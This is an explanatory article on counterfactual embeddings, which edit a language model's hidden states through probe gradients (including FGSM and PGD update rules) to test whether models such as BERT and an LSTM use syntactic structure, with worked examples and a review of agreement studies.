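# Counterfactual embeddings from probe gradients: testing whether language models use syntax

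## Hidden states, probes and the question of use

A counterfactual embedding is an internal vector of a neural language model that a researcher has edited so that a small classifier, called a probe, detects a different property in it. The property is usually syntactic, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, or which noun a phrase modifies. If the model's predictions then change as the new property implies, this is evidence that the model uses the property. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used an early form of this edit to correct agreement errors in a recurrent network. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) applied the idea to whole parse trees in the model BERT. It took the word "counterfactual" from the literature on causal inference, because the edited vector represents what the original would have been if the sentence had a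 different structure.

### Hidden states

A language model assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them. It computes these probabilities in stages, and at each stage it represents every word with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. This vector is the word's hidden state, or embedding.

In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the stages follow the sentence word by word. At time step $t$ each layer holds two vectors, and both count as hidden states. The memory cell $c_t$ carries information forward, and the hidden activation $h_t$ is the part of it that the network passes on to the next layer or to the output:

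$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is a candidate for new content. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ have values between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each word. A unit can use these gates to store a subject's grammatical number. At the subject, the input gate opens and the forget gate clears the old content. Over the following words, the input gate stays nearly shut and the forget gate stays near 1, so the stored value survives. The output gate opens just before the verb. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) reports two units that behave much like this, one for singular subjects and one for plural. The network came from *Colorless green recurrent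 networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018), and Giulianelli and colleagues edited the same one. It has two layers of 650 units and was trained only to predict the next word.

A Transformer processes the words of its input in parallel, through a series of layers. It starts with one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word), which encodes the token and its position. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token, partly from a weighted mixture of the other tokens' vectors, called attention. The larger version of BERT, a Transformer built at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each vector. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 240 hidden states, not counting the ten input vectors.

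BERT is a masked-word model. During training, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to restore the originals from the context on both sides. GPT-2, a Transformer from OpenAI, is a next-word model. It predicts each word from the words before it, and its attention covers no later words. The difference matters for syntax because the beginning of a sentence often leaves its structure open. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, give the example "I watched her duck", which could continue with "quack" or with "under the table". BERT's vector for "duck" can reflect the continuation, while GPT-2's depends only on the words up to that point.

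### Agreement and ambiguity

To test whether a language model uses syntax, a researcher needs sentences in which the right output depends on structure and cannot be predicted from simpler cues. Some English sentences with present-tense verbs meet this requirement, because the verb agrees in number with its subject. The standard example, from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg's *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although the closer noun, "cabinet", is singular. A noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number is called an attractor. A model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would produce "is". In the usual test, described in the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), the researcher gives a language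 model the words before the verb and compares the probabilities of the singular and plural forms.

The agreement test is weak without attractors. Linzen and colleagues trained one network only on the nouns before each verb, and it still chose the right verb number in about 95% of cases from Wikipedia. When the last intervening noun was an attractor, the noun-only networks made errors in 40% to 46% of sentences, compared with about 6% for a network trained on the full word sequence. Meaning can also reveal the correct number, so Gulordava and colleagues added nonsense sentences such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously". Their LSTMs predicted agreement reliably on these sentences too.

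Unlike agreement, which has one right answer, an attachment ambiguity gives a sentence two valid parses (analyses of which words belong together) that differ in what some phrase or clause belongs to. Tucker and colleagues built their test sentences on four such patterns. In the first two, a blank marks a hidden word that BERT has to fill in. The other two come with a question for a version of BERT further trained to answer questions.

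| Sentence | One parse | The other parse | Output that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling. | "The boy and the dog" is one phrase | "The dog" starts a new clause | "were" or "was" |
| When the dog scratched the vet ____ ran. | The dog scratched the vet | The dog scratched, and the vet ran | "she" or "immediately" |
| The girl saw the boy with the telescope. | The telescope goes with the seeing | The telescope goes with the boy | Answer to "Who had the telescope?" |
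| The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge. | The relative clause covers women and men | It covers the men only | Answer to "Who was desperate?" |

The two parses in each row have the same words, so moving a hidden state from one parse to the other changes the structure but not the input. Both parses are also valid readings, so the edit is not meant to cause a mistake, whereas an adversarial attack on an image classifier is.

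### Probes

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the general definition. Let $f$ be the model under study and $f_l(x)$ its hidden states at layer $l$ for an input $x$. A probe is a second function $g$ that maps those states to a predicted property:

$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

To train the probe $g$, a researcher runs the model over sentences labeled for the property, saves the hidden states, and adjusts the parameters of $g$ to reduce the probe loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The model itself stays frozen throughout. Accuracy on sentences outside the training set indicates how well $g$ can recover the property. For grammatical number, the probe can be as simple as a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, converted into a probability of "plural". In the LSTM work of 2018, such probes are called diagnostic classifiers.

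A parse tree needs more than a two-way label. In a dependency tree, every word except the root hangs from one other word, its head, and the distance between two words is the number of edges on the path that joins them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" stands right beside "was" in the string but four edges away in the tree, while "chef" is one edge away. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether hidden states reproduce these distances geometrically. Their distance probe multiplies each state by a matrix $B$ and takes the squared distance between the results:

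$$v = B(h_i-h_j), \qquad d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = v^T v$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states of words $i$ and $j$, $v$ is the difference between them after multiplication by $B$, and $v^T v$ is the sum of the squares of its entries. The entries of $B$ are the probe's only parameters, and training chooses them to minimise the gap between predicted and true distances $d_T$ over all pairs of words in a parsed corpus:

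$$\min_B \sum_\ell \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{T_\ell}(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \right|$$

The index $\ell$ runs over sentences, and dividing by the squared sentence length $|s_\ell|^2$ keeps long sentences from dominating. Squared distance suits trees. If each edge of a tree has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and neighbouring words sit one unit apart along their edge, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two words equals the number of edges between them.

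Distances alone do not show which of two neighbours is the head. For that Hewitt and Manning trained a depth probe, whose prediction for a word is the squared norm

$$\|Bh_i\|^2 = (Bh_i)^T(Bh_i)$$

with a separately trained $B$. The target is the word's depth, its number of edges from the root. Of two neighbouring words, the deeper one depends on the other.

The two readings of the sentence about the vet give different distances and depths. If the dog scratched the vet, "vet" is one edge from "scratched" and two from the root, "ran", so its depth is two. If the vet is the one who ran, "vet" is one edge from "ran" and two from "scratched", so its depth is one. A researcher can use the numbers from either reading as the target for a structural probe.

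On newspaper text parsed by hand, the distance probe recovered 82.5% of the edges from layer 15 of the larger BERT. Linking each word to the next one recovers 48.9%, and a probe on an untrained recurrent layer over context-free word vectors recovered 59.8%. These baselines matter because a probe is trained on parsed sentences and might learn to parse by itself. The comparison makes it unlikely that most of the probe's accuracy comes from $B$ having learned to parse, but it is much weaker evidence about what BERT does with the trees.

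### Encoding and use

A competent reader can usually work out a sentence's parse from its words, and every hidden state is computed from those words. If the hidden states preserve enough of the input, a probe can recover the parse from them, whether or not any later layer depends on it. For example, the first entry of a hidden state might be 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. If the next layer multiplies that entry by zero, the entry has no effect on the output, but a probe can still recover the subject's number from it with perfect accuracy.

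Tucker and colleagues distinguish between two sets of features in the same hidden state, those that the probe uses and those that the rest of the model uses. The sets may overlap, but high probe accuracy does not show that they do.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can detect information a trained network does not need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the answers apart. A probe for tense reached 82.8% accuracy on a model trained on this set, compared with 82.9% on a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. The pretrained word vectors may have supplied the tense information. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead,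 accuracy fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same for both kinds of training. In another experiment, on strings of letters, they placed the letter "c" at random in the data, where it had no bearing on the task, and probes still detected it well above chance.

The sentence encoders in that study were small and were not language models, so the figures do not carry over to BERT or GPT-2, but they still count against inferring use from probe accuracy. Probe accuracy can still be a clue to use, since Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models tended to follow a property more when it was easier to extract. Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some prefer linear probes, which are less able to compute the property themselves, and others argue that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of the information present. That dispute is about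 measuring what a hidden state encodes, and settling it would not show whether the model uses that information.

In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt separates observational studies, which examine a model's behaviour, from constructive ones, which train probes. Observational studies have the opposite weakness to probing. A good score on agreement is behaviour that matters, but it does not identify the internal representation behind it. To connect a representation to behaviour, a researcher has to intervene. Lakretz and colleagues did so by deletion. When they fixed their plural unit at zero, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" dropped from 92% to 48%. Deletion can show that a model needs something, but not what the model would have predicted if the same words had had a different parse.

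A counterfactual embedding allows that comparison. The researcher splits the model at some layer $k$, runs the sentence through the first part, and extracts the hidden states. Gradient descent then changes those states, with the probe held fixed, until the probe predicts the other label or parse. The researcher runs the edited states through the rest of the model and compares the output with the original. If the later layers use the structure that the probe detects, then for "When the dog scratched the vet ____ ran", an edit towards the parse in which the vet ran should make "immediately" more probable and "she" less probable.

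## Computing a counterfactual embedding

Tucker and colleagues write the split at layer $k$ as two functions, which make up the model $M$ when one is applied after the other:

$$M = M_{k+} \circ M_{k-}$$

The lower part, $M_{k-}$, consists of the first $k$ layers and turns a sentence $s$ into $z$, the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of all its tokens at layer $k$. The upper part, $M_{k+}$, consists of the remaining layers and turns $z$ into an output, such as a probability for each word that could fill a blank. It has no other access to the sentence, so it processes an edited $z$ exactly as it would an original one. In an LSTM, the cut comes between two time steps. Giulianelli and colleagues stopped the network after the subject, changed its hidden activation and memory cell, and then fed in the rest of the sentence.

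### The procedure

1. Freeze the parameters of the model and of the trained probe $g$.
2. Run the sentence through $M_{k-}$ and store $z$.
3. Make a copy $z'$, which starts out equal to $z$.
4. Choose the target label $y$, for example "singular" where the probe now predicts "plural", or the other parse of an ambiguous sentence.
5. Compute the probe loss $L(g(z'), y)$ and its gradient with respect to $z'$.
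6. Move $z'$ a short way against the gradient.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the loss meets a stopping rule.
8. Run $z'$ through $M_{k+}$ and compare the output with the original output $M(s)$.

The gradient passes only through the probe, and the upper part of the model is not used until step 8. The procedure optimizes the embedding to change the probe's prediction, not the model's output, so only a change in the output is informative.

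*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) develops a similar method from work by Kos, Fischer and Song on image generators. There, an encoder compresses an image into a vector, a probe-guided edit moves the vector towards another class of image, and a decoder turns the edited vector back into an image. Davies and colleagues treat the lower layers of a language model as the encoder and the upper layers as the decoder.

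The researcher also has to decide which hidden states to edit. Tucker and colleagues edited the states of the whole sentence at one layer. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on move sequences from the board game Othello and edited only the vector of the latest move. The vectors of earlier moves still reflect the old board after this edit, and attention in the higher layers mixes them back in, so they repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. Davies and colleagues avoided the problem by editing the masked word's state in the final layer of BERT and of RoBERTa, a later model of the same design. The model predicts the masked word from that vector alone, so no later layer can restore the old value from the other words.

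### The gradient for a logistic probe

The simple probe for number, with $a$ as its weighted sum (the score) and $p$ as the probability of "plural", has the form

$$a = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The weights $w$ and the bias $b$ come from training. With the target label written as $y = 1$ for plural and $y = 0$ for singular, the usual probe loss is the cross-entropy

$$L = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

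The chain rule gives the gradient as a product of three derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial h} = \frac{p-y}{p(1-p)} \cdot p(1-p) \cdot w = (p-y)\,w$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - \eta\,(p-y)\,w$$

Every step runs along $w$. The hidden state $h$ affects only the step's length, through the gap between the probe's prediction $p$ and the target $y$, so the steps shrink as $p$ approaches $y$.

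### An example in two dimensions

Take a hidden state with two entries, $h = (1, 0.5)$, and a probe with $w = (2, -1)$ and no bias. The score is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, so $p = 0.818$ and the probe predicts "plural". For the target "singular", $y = 0$ and the gradient is $0.818 \times (2, -1)$, or about $(1.635, -0.818)$. A step of size 0.5 gives

$$h' = (1, 0.5) - 0.5 \times (1.635, -0.818) = (0.182, 0.909)$$

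The score is now $-0.544$ and $p$ is 0.367, so the probe predicts "singular".

Whether the edit changes the model's output depends on what the next layer computes from $h$. If the layer takes the dot product with $(1, 0)$, the result is the first entry of $h$, which falls from 1 to 0.182, and any output that depends on it will change. If the layer instead takes the dot product with $(1, 2)$, the result is $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$ before the edit and $0.182 + 2 \times 0.909 = 2$ after it. Moving $h$ along $w = (2, -1)$ cannot change this result because $(1, 2)$ and $w$ are at right angles, so the output stays the same even though the probe's prediction has flipped.

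The second layer may still use grammatical number. Plural and singular subjects might differ along both directions, with the probe using one copy of the information and the layer using the other. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) illustrate this problem with a similar two-dimensional picture and build dropout probes to address it.

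### The gradient for structural probes

When the target is a parse tree, the loss compares many numbers at once. An edit through a distance probe uses the loss that trained the probe, with the distances $d'_{ij}$ of the target parse in place of the true ones. If $D_{ij} = (h_i-h_j)^T B^T B\,(h_i-h_j)$ is the squared distance that the probe predicts, the loss for one sentence of $n$ words is

$$L = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|d'_{ij} - D_{ij}\right|$$

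The derivative of $D_{ij}$ with respect to $h_i$ is $2B^TB(h_i-h_j)$. The absolute value adds only a sign, which is $+1$ if the predicted distance is too large and $-1$ if it is too small. The double sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the full gradient for word $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{sgn}(D_{ij}-d'_{ij})\; 2B^TB\,(h_i-h_j)$$

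Gradient descent subtracts this vector, which pulls $h_i$ towards words that are too far away for the target parse and pushes it away from words that are too close. Changing one attachment therefore alters the states of many words. Suppose the hidden states for "When the dog scratched the vet ____ ran" match the reading in which the dog scratched the vet, and the target is the reading in which the vet ran. In the target parse, "vet" is one edge closer to "ran", so the update pulls their vectors together. "Vet" is also one edge further from both "scratched" and "dog", so the update pushes its vector and theirs apart.

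The formula also limits what a plain gradient step can change. Each pair of words contributes equal and opposite updates to their two hidden states, so the average of the sentence's hidden states stays the same. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt describes $B^TB$ as an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Any component of the thousand-dimensional hidden state that $B$ maps to zero, like the direction $(1, 2)$ in the earlier example, has zero length under this rule and receives no update. If the upper part of the model relied only on such components, the step would change the probe's tree without changing the model's output.

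For a depth probe, *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) gives the loss as the average gap between a word's depth in the tree and the squared length $\|Bh_i\|^2$. With $t_i$ as the depth of word $i$ in the target parse, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{n}\operatorname{sgn}(\|Bh_i\|^2 - t_i)\; 2B^TB\,h_i$$

Here each word's vector changes independently of the others. It grows or shrinks until its squared length, as measured by $B$, matches the word's target depth. In the example, the target depth of "vet" falls from two to one, so its vector must shrink.

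### What a multi-layer probe changes

A logistic probe pushes every hidden state along the same line. A probe with more than one layer has no such fixed direction. Suppose it first multiplies $h$ by a matrix $V$, replaces every negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU), and then takes a weighted sum with weights $u$. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (p-y)\,V^T\big(m(h)\circ u\big)$$

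The vector $m(h)$ has a 1 for each intermediate unit with a positive input and a 0 for the others. Because $m(h)$ depends on $h$, two sentences with the same label can be edited in different directions.

To see the effect in a variation on the example, let the score be $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are now the two entries of a single hidden state. At $(1, 0.5)$ both units are active and the gradient is $(2, -1)$, as before. At $(1, -0.5)$ the second unit is off and the gradient is $(2, 0)$, so the edit changes only the first entry. At $(-1, -0.5)$ both units are off and the gradient is zero, so the edit changes nothing. The direction can also change during an edit. Starting from $(1, 0.5)$ with steps of 0.5, the first entry turns negative on the second step, and after that only the second entry moves. The dot product with $(1, 2)$, which stayed at 2 under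 the linear probe, is 2.25 after the third step.

Non-linear probes let a researcher edit properties that no linear probe can read well. Tucker and colleagues used distance probes with two and three layers as well as linear ones in 2021, and Li and colleagues used a two-layer probe for the Othello board. Davies and colleagues also see a use for comparing the two kinds, because if linear and non-linear probes produced edits with about the same effect, this would support the view that the model stores the property in a linear subspace. They acknowledge that a method open to any differentiable probe can guarantee little about how much it damages other information in the hidden state.

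### Update rules

Researchers differ in how far they follow the gradient. Giulianelli and colleagues took one step, with a step size of 0.5 chosen by trial, which moved the probe's prediction slightly closer to the right label. They wanted to nudge the network without disrupting it, and did not require the probe's prediction to flip.

In 2021 Tucker and colleagues went much further along the gradient. They used Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each entry's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, with a learning rate of 0.0001. They stopped only when the probe loss had not improved for 5,000 updates in a row, although brief trials with shorter waits, down to 50 updates, gave similar results. One edit took less than a minute on a desktop graphics card, and edits run in batches of 80 took under a second each on average.

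Davies and colleagues describe this as a targeted but unconstrained attack, because nothing limits how far the hidden state travels. They borrowed two bounded rules from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step in which every entry changes by the same amount $\epsilon$:

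$$h' = h - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_h L(g(h), y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry's gradient, so each entry moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the loss. If no entry may change by more than $\epsilon$ and the loss is close to linear over that range, this step lowers the loss as much as possible. For a logistic probe, no other step within this limit lowers the loss more.

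Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat as the stronger, multi-step form of FGSM, repeats smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$h^{t+1} = \Pi_{N(h)}\Big(h^t - \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_{h^t} L(g(h^t), y)\big)\Big), \qquad N(h) = \{h' : \max_j |h'_j - h_j| \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $h^0 = h$. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves any entry outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can account for changes in the gradient's direction when the probe has multiple layers.

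The minus signs here replace the plus sign in the original attack. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to raise the loss on the correct label, whereas an edit towards a chosen label has to lower the loss on that label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions. Davies and colleagues print a plus sign, as do Canby, Davies and colleagues in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), but both papers describe minimising the loss for the target, which requires a minus sign.

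The rules give different results even on the two-dimensional example. Each row of the table starts from $h = (1, 0.5)$, where $p$ is 0.818 and the dot products with $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$ are 1 and 2.

| Rule | Edited state | $p$ | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 0.5 | (0.182, 0.909) | 0.367 | 0.182 | 2 |
| Gradient steps of size 0.5 until the loss is below 0.05 | (−0.791, 1.396) | 0.048 | −0.791 | 2 |
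| Adam, with very small steps, until the loss is 0.05 | (−0.490, 1.990) | 0.049 | −0.490 | 3.490 |
| FGSM with $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.769 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| FGSM with $\epsilon$ = 0.6 | (0.4, 1.1) | 0.426 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

On this linear probe, PGD with enough steps ends at the same points as FGSM, because the signs never change. The last column shows a side effect of FGSM and Adam. FGSM discards the sizes of the gradient's entries, and Adam's rescaling evens them out, so with this probe both rules move $h$ along $(-1, 1)$ instead of $(-2, 1)$. This changes the value a layer receives even if the layer's direction is at right angles to $w$. In a real hidden state, the part of the step at right angles to $w$ is spread over hundreds of dimensions, so any one direction usually receives little of it. Still, it can change an output even when the model and the probe share no direction.

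### Step size, stopping loss and distance limit

The step size sets how far the state moves before the researcher computes a new gradient. With only one step, it also determines whether the probe's prediction flips. In the example, any step size below about 0.37 would have left the prediction at "plural". With repeated steps, a large step size can overshoot the target. The logistic loss reduces this risk because its gradient shrinks near the target. A structural probe's loss does not, because it uses an absolute value, whose slope is equally steep at any distance from the target. Near the solution, the state therefore jumps back and forth by an amount that depends on the step size. This is one reason to combine a small step size with a stopping rule based on patience.

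The edit stops when the probe loss falls below a chosen value, called the stopping loss, which controls how strongly the probe must support the target. In the example, gradient steps of size 0.5 bring the loss below 0.3 after two steps and below 0.05 after eight. The six extra steps do not change the predicted label, but they move the first entry from −0.185 to −0.791. In 2022 Tucker and colleagues compared stopping losses between 0.05 and 0.3 for their structural probes. Lower values required more gradient steps and usually had larger effects on the model's output. They suspected that the lowest values sometimes produced hidden states unlike any that the model computes from real text. Reporting only that the probe's prediction flipped therefore leaves out much of what determines the size of the effect.

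With a logistic probe, the edit does not converge in the same way. The loss keeps falling as $h$ moves further along the line, because $p$ approaches 0 without reaching it, so the edit needs a threshold or a distance limit as a stopping rule.

The distance limit $\epsilon$ caps the change in each entry, regardless of the probe's output. Davies and colleagues tried limits of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 on the final layers of BERT and RoBERTa. They chose 0.1 because hardly any predictions changed below it, while at 0.3 even random changes considerably damaged the models' predictions. For PGD they used 40 steps of $\epsilon/10$, although an entry can reach its limit in 10. Canby and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ from 0.005 to 5.0 in BERT. Higher limits generally changed the target property more completely but less selectively, with more change to other properties.

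Even a small limit $\epsilon$ on the change to each entry can let an FGSM step flip a high-dimensional probe's prediction, because the effects on the score add up across entries. If a logistic probe has $n$ weights of average size $m$, the step changes its score by $\epsilon m n$, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out for classifiers in general. In the example, the two weights have an average size of 1.5, so the score changes by $3\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ must exceed 0.5 to flip the prediction. With 768 weights of average size 0.05, $\epsilon = 0.1$ changes the score by 3.84.

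None of the three settings singles out one correct edited state. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. For image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points near the same image, and the runs ended at widely separated points with nearly the same loss. Those classifiers were non-linear networks, whose loss has many local optima, and a linear probe has a simpler loss landscape. With a multi-layer probe, however, the result suggests that many different edits could satisfy the probe equally well. Starting from the original $z$ and moving in small steps favours an edited state near the original, but it does not ensure that this is the state the model would have computed for the other parse.

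### Four possible outcomes

After the edit, the experimenter checks whether the probe now predicts the target and whether the model's output has moved in the direction the target implies.

| | Output moved as the target implies | Output did not move |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe flipped** | The upper layers seem to use the property, through features that the probe also relies on | The upper layers seem not to use the features that the probe relies on |
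| **Probe did not flip** | A partial change was enough for the model, or the edit altered something else that the output depends on | The edit failed, and the result says nothing about use |

The top left cell would be evidence of causal use, but its strength depends on how specific the shift in predictions is. For the sentence about the vet, a shift from "she" to "immediately" fits the new parse, whereas a shift to an unrelated word would suggest that the edit damaged the embedding. Even a shift that fits the parse could arise because the gradient-guided search exploited quirks of the network, as adversarial examples do.

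When an edit flips the probe's prediction but leaves the model's output unchanged, Tucker and colleagues suggest that the probe may have been over-interpreting the hidden states, for instance by working out the parse itself. They consider such cases worth reporting because they reveal a mismatch between probe and model. But as the example with $(1, 2)$ shows, the model may use the property and read it from a different copy. The output could also stay the same if the edit came at too late a layer, after the model had already used the parse and encoded the results in other features.

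Tucker and colleagues did not study edits that change the model's output but not the probe's prediction, though they considered this a promising direction. A small step or a tight limit can easily produce such edits. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the probe in the example still gives "plural" a probability of 0.769, but the embedding's first entry has fallen from 1 to 0.9. If the model switched verb forms when that entry reached 0.95, its output would change before the probe's prediction did. Comparing the edit with a random change of the same size can help distinguish this case from general damage, since the random change should not favour the verb form that the target implies.

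If neither the probe's prediction nor the model's output changes, the researcher can try a larger step, a lower stopping loss or a higher distance limit, which will often flip the prediction. If a multi-layer probe's gradient is zero at the starting point, the researcher needs a different fix, for example moving the embedding a small random distance before the first step.

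## Correcting number agreement in an LSTM

Giulianelli and colleagues used an early form of this procedure on the two-layer LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. They used probes first to find where and when the network represents grammatical number, and then to edit its representation at the subject. After the edit, the network chose the right verb form more often.

### The agreement test

The test contains 41 English sentences that Gulordava and colleagues extracted from a parsed corpus. In each one, at least three words separate two words that must agree in number. The researchers also made nine nonsense variants of every sentence, 369 in all, by replacing each content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A model is scored as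 in the usual agreement test, on the second of the two agreeing words. Always picking the form more frequent in the training text scores 65.9% on the original sentences and 42.5% on the variants.

As the example shows, some items test agreement between two verbs rather than between a subject and its verb. In one of the test's two constructions, a clause separates the subject from its verb. In the other, "and" or "or" joins two verbs that share a subject. The LSTMs scored 89.6% on original sentences of the first kind and 67.5% on those of the second. Since the overall score was 81.0%, about 25 of the 41 sentences must be of the first kind and 16 of the second. Gulordava and colleagues suspect that ambiguity lowered the score on joined verbs. In "if you have any questions or needs", for example, "needs" can also be read as a noun.

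Giulianelli and colleagues treat the whole test as subject-verb agreement, without separating the two constructions. Before any edit, they measured accuracies of 78.1% on the original sentences and 70.7% on the variants. They could not explain why these were slightly below the published 81.0% and 74.1%. Part of the difference may arise because the published scores average five trained networks, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.6 points, whereas the replication used one.

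### Reading number from ten components

Each of the LSTM's two layers has a hidden activation, a memory cell and three gates, which gives ten vectors per word. Giulianelli and colleagues collected these vectors for 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. They labelled each vector by whether the main verb was singular or plural, and trained a separate probe for each of the ten components. They then tested the probes on two groups of 50 to 100 sentences. In one group the network had given the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong form, and in the other it had done the reverse.

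| Component | First layer, network right | First layer, network wrong | Second layer, network right | Second layer, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

These accuracies are averages over the words of a sentence and over several sentence lengths and attractor positions, and chance is about 0.5. Number is easiest to read from the second layer, especially its memory cell. The gap between sentences the network got right and those it got wrong is a first hint that the probes read something the network uses, because their training labels contained no information about the network's choices. However, a difficult sentence could mislead the probe and the network independently.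 Some of the accuracy also has nothing to do with the subject. In the thesis *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, Hupkes (2020), one of the experiment's authors, points out that the probes beat chance even before the subject appears. An earlier word such as "a" may already indicate the subject's number.

Probe accuracy was highest around the subject and the verb and lower in between, although the network must retain the subject's number throughout to choose the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that the network stores number in a different form between the two. They trained a separate probe on the second layer's memory cell at each time step and tested it at all the others, using sentences with the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. When the network had chosen the right verb, probes trained at the subject or the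 verb did poorly at other steps, but probes trained in between lost little accuracy on one another's steps. The probe from step 4, just after the attractor, transferred best. The researchers concluded that the network encodes number in a short-lived form around the subject and in a more stable form afterwards.

A second matrix compares the ten components at step 4. Probes for the second layer's hidden activation and memory cell were the most accurate, at 0.92 and 0.90, and were nearly interchangeable. The memory-cell probe scored 0.85 on hidden activations, and the hidden-activation probe scored 0.89 on memory cells. The LSTM's equations partly explain this similarity. Since $h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$ and the output gate is never negative, each entry of the hidden activation has the same sign as the corresponding entry of the memory cell.

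### Where errors begin

For sentences with the wrong verb, accuracy in the time-step matrix was already lower at the first two steps, before the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues inferred that the network had often stored the subject's number badly from the start, so they chose to edit at the subject. After the attractor, at steps 4 and 5, accuracy fell below chance. A two-way probe that does worse than chance is still picking up a signal, most likely the attractor's number in this case, although they took the result to mean that the information was gone.

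Later work on the same network supports that reading. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe at the subject, using all memory cells except those of the two number units. Its predictions reversed at the attractor. They traced this to units that encode the number of the most recent noun, and identified ten such units in the second layer. The two number units kept the subject's number across the attractor, and almost always held the right value even when the network chose the wrong verb.

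Hupkes compared how the two number units behaved in sentences the network got right and in sentences it got wrong. In sentences built from a template, such as "The boys near the car greet", the units behaved virtually identically in both groups, so the errors cannot have begun with these units encoding the subject's number incorrectly. In Wikipedia sentences like those of the 2018 study, the units' behaviour differed somewhat between the groups, most clearly just before the verb, and the difference seemed to come mainly from the forget and output gates.

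In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) used gradients to trace how a noun's number affects the verb. They took the midpoint between the word vectors of a noun's singular and plural forms as a version of the noun without number. They then calculated how much the noun's departure from this midpoint contributes to the difference in score between the right and wrong verb forms. The chain rule divides that contribution among all the paths through the network's gates from noun to verb. Most of the subject's contribution ran along a single path. An attractor did not weaken this contribution but added one of the opposite sign along an equivalent path of its own. The network chose the wrong verb form if the attractor's contribution was larger.

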